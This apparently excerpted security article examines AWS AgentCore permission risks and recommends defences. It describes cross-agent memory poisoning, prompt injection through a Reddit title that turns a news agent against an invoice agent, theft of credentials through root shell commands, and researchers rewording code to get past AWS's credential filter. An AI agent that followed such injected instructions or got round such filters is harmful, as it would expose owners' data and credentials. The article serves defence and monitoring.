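Unit 42 demonstrated only part of this. The researchers used one agent's role to download another agent's image, where they found the ID of that second agent's memory store. An attacker would need that ID to reach the stored conversations. Unit 42 relied on the text of the policy for the other steps.

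Torkura (2026), in *AgentCore or AgentSore*, reports running all four steps in an AWS account in June 2026. Torkura created two agents for the test and gave the attacking one the toolkit's role. That agent read the other's conversations and planted an instruction that persisted across sessions. Torkura describes the prompt from one agent to the other only in general terms. The code interpreter step helps an attacker only if the account has an interpreter whose role is more powerful than the attacking agent's.

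These permissions can let an outsider send prompts through an authenticated caller without having AWS credentials. Suppose a company used the toolkit to deploy a news agent in the same account as its invoice agent. Someone could hide an instruction in a Reddit title telling the news agent to prompt the invoice agent. AWS would accept the call because the news agent's role has permission to make it. The attack would work only if the news agent's model followed the instruction and had a tool that could make the call.

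Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS in November 2025. AWS replied that the generated roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing. The fix is a custom role that names the agent's own memory store and image repository and can't invoke other agents unless the job requires it.

AWS recommends its newer AgentCore CLI for new projects. Neither study tested the roles the CLI creates, but AWS gives a similar warning about them. An agent deployed with the older toolkit presumably keeps its broad role until someone replaces it, so owners should check existing agents too.

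### Running commands without the model

BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* examines InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand, the permission to run single shell commands on an agent's machine. These commands run as root, with full control of the machine, and bypass the model and the owner's code. With this one permission, BeyondTrust obtained the execution role's credentials from both a runtime and a harness.

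BeyondTrust and AWS describe several conditions:

- **Login method:** The agent must accept signed requests. According to BeyondTrust, agents set to accept JWTs reject these calls.
- **Deployment date:** AWS's *Execute shell commands in AgentCore Runtime sessions* explains that agents created after 17 March 2026 support commands automatically. Owners must redeploy older agents before commands will work.
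- **Address:** The caller needs the agent's address, but anyone with permission to list the account's agents can look it up.
- **Session:** AWS describes commands as running in an active session, yet BeyondTrust's demonstration supplied a new session ID. Keeping the news agent's session ID secret therefore protects its saved files but not its role.

AWS lists both InvokeAgentRuntime and the command permission as required for harness callers, but BeyondTrust reports that the command permission alone was enough. An owner should deny the command action itself and not rely on callers lacking InvokeAgentRuntime.

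#### Why prompts and commands need separate grants

An invoice agent might have no shell and accept only the task name "reconcile". A caller with permission to prompt it can start an extra reconciliation, but one with permission to run commands can take the role's credentials and query the financial records directly. The fixed task, the list of permitted tools and the model's refusals restrict only the first caller.

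Separating the permissions helps less when the agent has a shell, as the news agent does, because a caller who is only allowed to send prompts can ask the model to run the same command.

Few callers need both permissions. AWS suggests using commands for work that should happen the same way every time, such as running software tests or saving code to a repository. A build system might need to run such commands, but the news agent's trigger function only needs to send a prompt.

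BeyondTrust recommends denying the command permission across the organisation, except for roles on an approved list. Its sample policy covers only the action for single commands. AWS also supports interactive shells on agents created after 5 June 2026, so an owner who copies the policy should add the action for those shells.

#### Reusing the role in a new agent

Someone who can't call an existing agent may still be able to use its role. BeyondTrust describes how a person with permission to create agents and pass roles to them could deploy a new agent with a role of their choice. Denying calls to the news agent wouldn't prevent this, because the new agent has a different address. Denying commands might not prevent it either, since the new agent could contain code that reads the credentials.

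AWS's ready-made full-access policy lets its holders pass any role with "BedrockAgentCore" in its name to the service, and the starter toolkit puts that string in the name of every execution role it creates. Owners should limit who may pass the role. They can also name one agent's full address in the role's trust policy, as AWS recommends, so that a new agent can't assume it.

### Borrowing a code interpreter's role

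Sonrai Security, a cloud security company, had already found a similar problem with code interpreters. AWS lets an owner give an interpreter its own execution role, for example to read files from a storage bucket. Sonrai's *AWS AgentCore* showed that a person or program with the right permissions could call the interpreter directly, without using an agent. The submitted code ran with the interpreter's role, so anyone who could invoke the interpreter could effectively use that role.

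AWS offers a sandbox mode that cuts an interpreter off from the internet. In its first report, Sonrai Security found that a sandboxed interpreter could still reach some storage operations. Sonrai's *Sandboxed to Compromised* then showed that a caller could also extract the role's credentials and use them outside the sandbox. AWS rejected code containing certain text associated with the credentials service, but Sonrai easily got around this filter.

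AWS replied that access to the credentials was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for limiting the role. AWS also published a page explaining that the credentials are available in every network mode.

The problem affects only interpreters that have a role. BeyondTrust recommends creating an interpreter without a role when its code doesn't need access to AWS. For predictable work, Sonrai suggests replacing the interpreter with a small function that performs only predefined operations, which the agent calls through a gateway. If the job needs an interpreter with a role, only the agents that use it should have permission to invoke it.

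Sonrai also complained that AgentCore had no resource-based policies, which left organisation-wide denies as the only central way to restrict callers. Kamino's test showed that agents now support such policies, but an owner should check that a code interpreter does too before relying on a policy for one.

### Did the customer choose these permissions?

AWS told Unit 42 and Sonrai, in effect, that customers control these permissions and that the service works as designed. This is accurate but incomplete. Each of the researchers' calls succeeded because a policy allowed it, but a permission is better evidence that a caller can be trusted if someone granted it knowingly.

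The only choice a developer made with the starter toolkit may have been to leave out a role name. Anyone who opened the generated policy could see that it covered every agent in the account, but a reviewer who relied on the toolkit's documentation could have missed this. The execution role shown in AWS's *Runtime Permissions* can read every image repository, but has none of the permissions over memory, interpreters and other agents that Unit 42 found.

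An ordinary review of the invoice agent could miss the problem too, because a reviewer asking who can prompt that agent would probably look at employees, scripts and the timer, and might not check the execution role of an unrelated news agent.

Granting the full-access policy is a more deliberate choice, because an administrator has to attach it. But AWS's toolkit documentation lists it among the permissions that developers need, and what it permits can change after it is attached. AWS's *BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess* shows a version last edited on 12 February 2026, which allows every AgentCore action on every AgentCore resource. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports shell command execution* (2026) announced the command API on 17 March. That version of the policy already covered the new action, so its holders gained permission to run commands as root without anyone editing the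 policy.

A reviewer comparing the policy's text before and after the announcement would have found no difference. AWS's log of changes to its managed policies doesn't mention command execution in its entries up to September 2026. The reviewer would have had to know about the new API and realise that the old wildcard included it.

AWS recommends custom policies but still offers the full-access policy as a way to use AgentCore. In December 2026, its sample execution role for container-based agents could read every image repository in the account's region, although the toolkit documentation shows how to limit the role to one repository.

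The interpreter's role is the grant that a developer most clearly chose. But a developer who attached a role for one agent might not have realised that every other permitted caller could use it too. AWS published its explanation only after Sonrai's second report.

AWS's reply settles who has to fix the permissions, but it doesn't show that existing callers should have them. SecureW2 calls the toolkit problem a failure of authorisation design, not a bug that AWS could patch. An owner should list every identity that may invoke the agent, including other agents' execution roles, and check the list again whenever AWS adds an invoke action. The explicit deny described earlier then blocks callers that the review missed.

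### Researchers' tests and real attacks

All of these findings come from researchers' demonstrations. Unit 42, BeyondTrust, Sonrai and Torkura do not report a real attacker using these permissions against a customer. In the same articles, Palo Alto Networks and Torkura's company, Mitigant, also promote products for finding such weaknesses. The studies are good evidence of what the permissions allow, but not of how often anyone abuses them.

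The lack of reported attacks is only weak reassurance, because CloudTrail doesn't record the prompts and commands that callers send to agents unless the owner turns that logging on. A company could have had an unwanted caller and kept no record of who it was. This uncertainty matters less for a scheduled agent than for a widely used chatbot. The news agent has two legitimate callers, so its owner loses almost nothing by distrusting all others.

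### Finding out who called an agent

CloudTrail divides AWS activity into management events, such as creating an agent, and data events, such as sending it a prompt. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, CloudTrail doesn't log data events by default, and AWS charges extra for logging them. Comparing CloudTrail with the agent's memory, as suggested earlier, therefore works only if the owner turned on data event logging before the incident.

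BeyondTrust says that shell command calls are invisible in CloudTrail until the owner enables data events. AWS's CloudTrail guide supports this, because it lists AgentCore runtimes and their endpoints among the resource types that owners must add explicitly. The sample command record that BeyondTrust published is also marked as a data event. AWS's page on shell commands says that CloudTrail records these calls but doesn't mention a setting, so readers could assume that none is needed.

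An owner should turn on logging for both the runtime and the runtime endpoint types. According to BeyondTrust, these also cover harnesses. The owner also needs to log the separate memory type to see who read or changed stored conversations.

No single log answers every question about a call:

| Log | On by default? | Identifies the caller? | Shows what the caller sent? | Shows the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
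| CloudTrail data events for agents | No | Yes | No | Only whether the call succeeded |
| Agent's command log in CloudWatch, AWS's log service | Yes | Only when matched with CloudTrail | Yes, the command | No |
| Code interpreter's application log | No | Only when matched with CloudTrail | Yes, the code | Yes |

CloudTrail records the caller's identity, the time, the network address and the agent they called. AWS tells owners to use the request ID to match that record with the command in CloudWatch. An investigator can then see who ran which command, but not what it returned.

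Memory changes are harder to reconstruct. In Torkura's test, CloudTrail logged that one agent had written to another's memory but hid the contents of the planted instruction, so the owner would have to inspect the memory itself to read it.

Prompts may appear in a runtime's application logs. Detection.FYI's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Containing Credentials* reproduces a detection rule that searches the prompt field in those logs for AWS access keys, private keys and Bedrock API keys. An owner should send a harmless test prompt to see whether its text appears. The owner should also limit access to the logs, because prompts can contain secrets. Anyone with the full-access policy can read AgentCore's log groups.

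Logs become less useful once a caller has stolen the execution role's credentials. Sonrai points out that CloudTrail attributes the caller's later actions to the role, so they can look like the agent's normal work. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* describes an alert that fires when an agent's role calls an AWS service it hasn't used before. The alert could catch a caller who used the news agent's role to explore the account, but it would probably miss one who used an invoice agent's role only to read invoices from the usual service.

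### An alert for the news agent

A scheduled agent is easy to monitor because its owner knows who should call it and when. This pseudocode checks each CloudTrail data event for the news agent:

```python
ALLOWED = {TRIGGER_ROLE, OPERATOR_ROLE}

def check_call(event):
    if event.agent != NEWS_AGENT:
        return
    if not event.action.startswith("InvokeAgentRuntime"):
        return

    if event.caller_role not in ALLOWED:
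        alert("Unexpected caller", event)
    elif event.caller_role == TRIGGER_ROLE:
        if event.action != "InvokeAgentRuntime":
            alert("Scheduler ran a command", event)
        elif event.time.minute > 5:
            alert("Scheduler called outside its hours", event)
```

The reporting script, another agent's execution role, or a caller with no role would trigger the first alert at any time of day. The second alert covers an intruder who has taken over the trigger function and also gained permission to run commands. The third allows five minutes after each hour for a delayed start. For a daily job, it would need to check the hour as well as the minute.

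BeyondTrust suggests another alert, which searches the command log for attempts to read the role's credentials. It is worth adding, but an attacker could try to evade it by rewording the command, as Sonrai did with a request to get past AWS's text filter. The alert above doesn't depend on a command's wording. For the news agent, any command from a caller other than the operator is suspicious, even if its text looks harmless.

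The owner should test the alert by making one call as the operator and one from a temporary role allowed to call the agent. Only the second call should trigger it. The test would also show whether AWS records the harness's internal calls under another identity, which could cause false alarms every hour.

An alert can't stop a call that AWS has already allowed. An intruder who controls the trigger function could also send a prompt at exactly 06:00, so the caller and time would both look right. The daily count of calls might reveal an extra run, but not a replaced prompt. To catch a replacement, the owner would need to log the prompts and compare each one with the two sentences in Hanchett's code.
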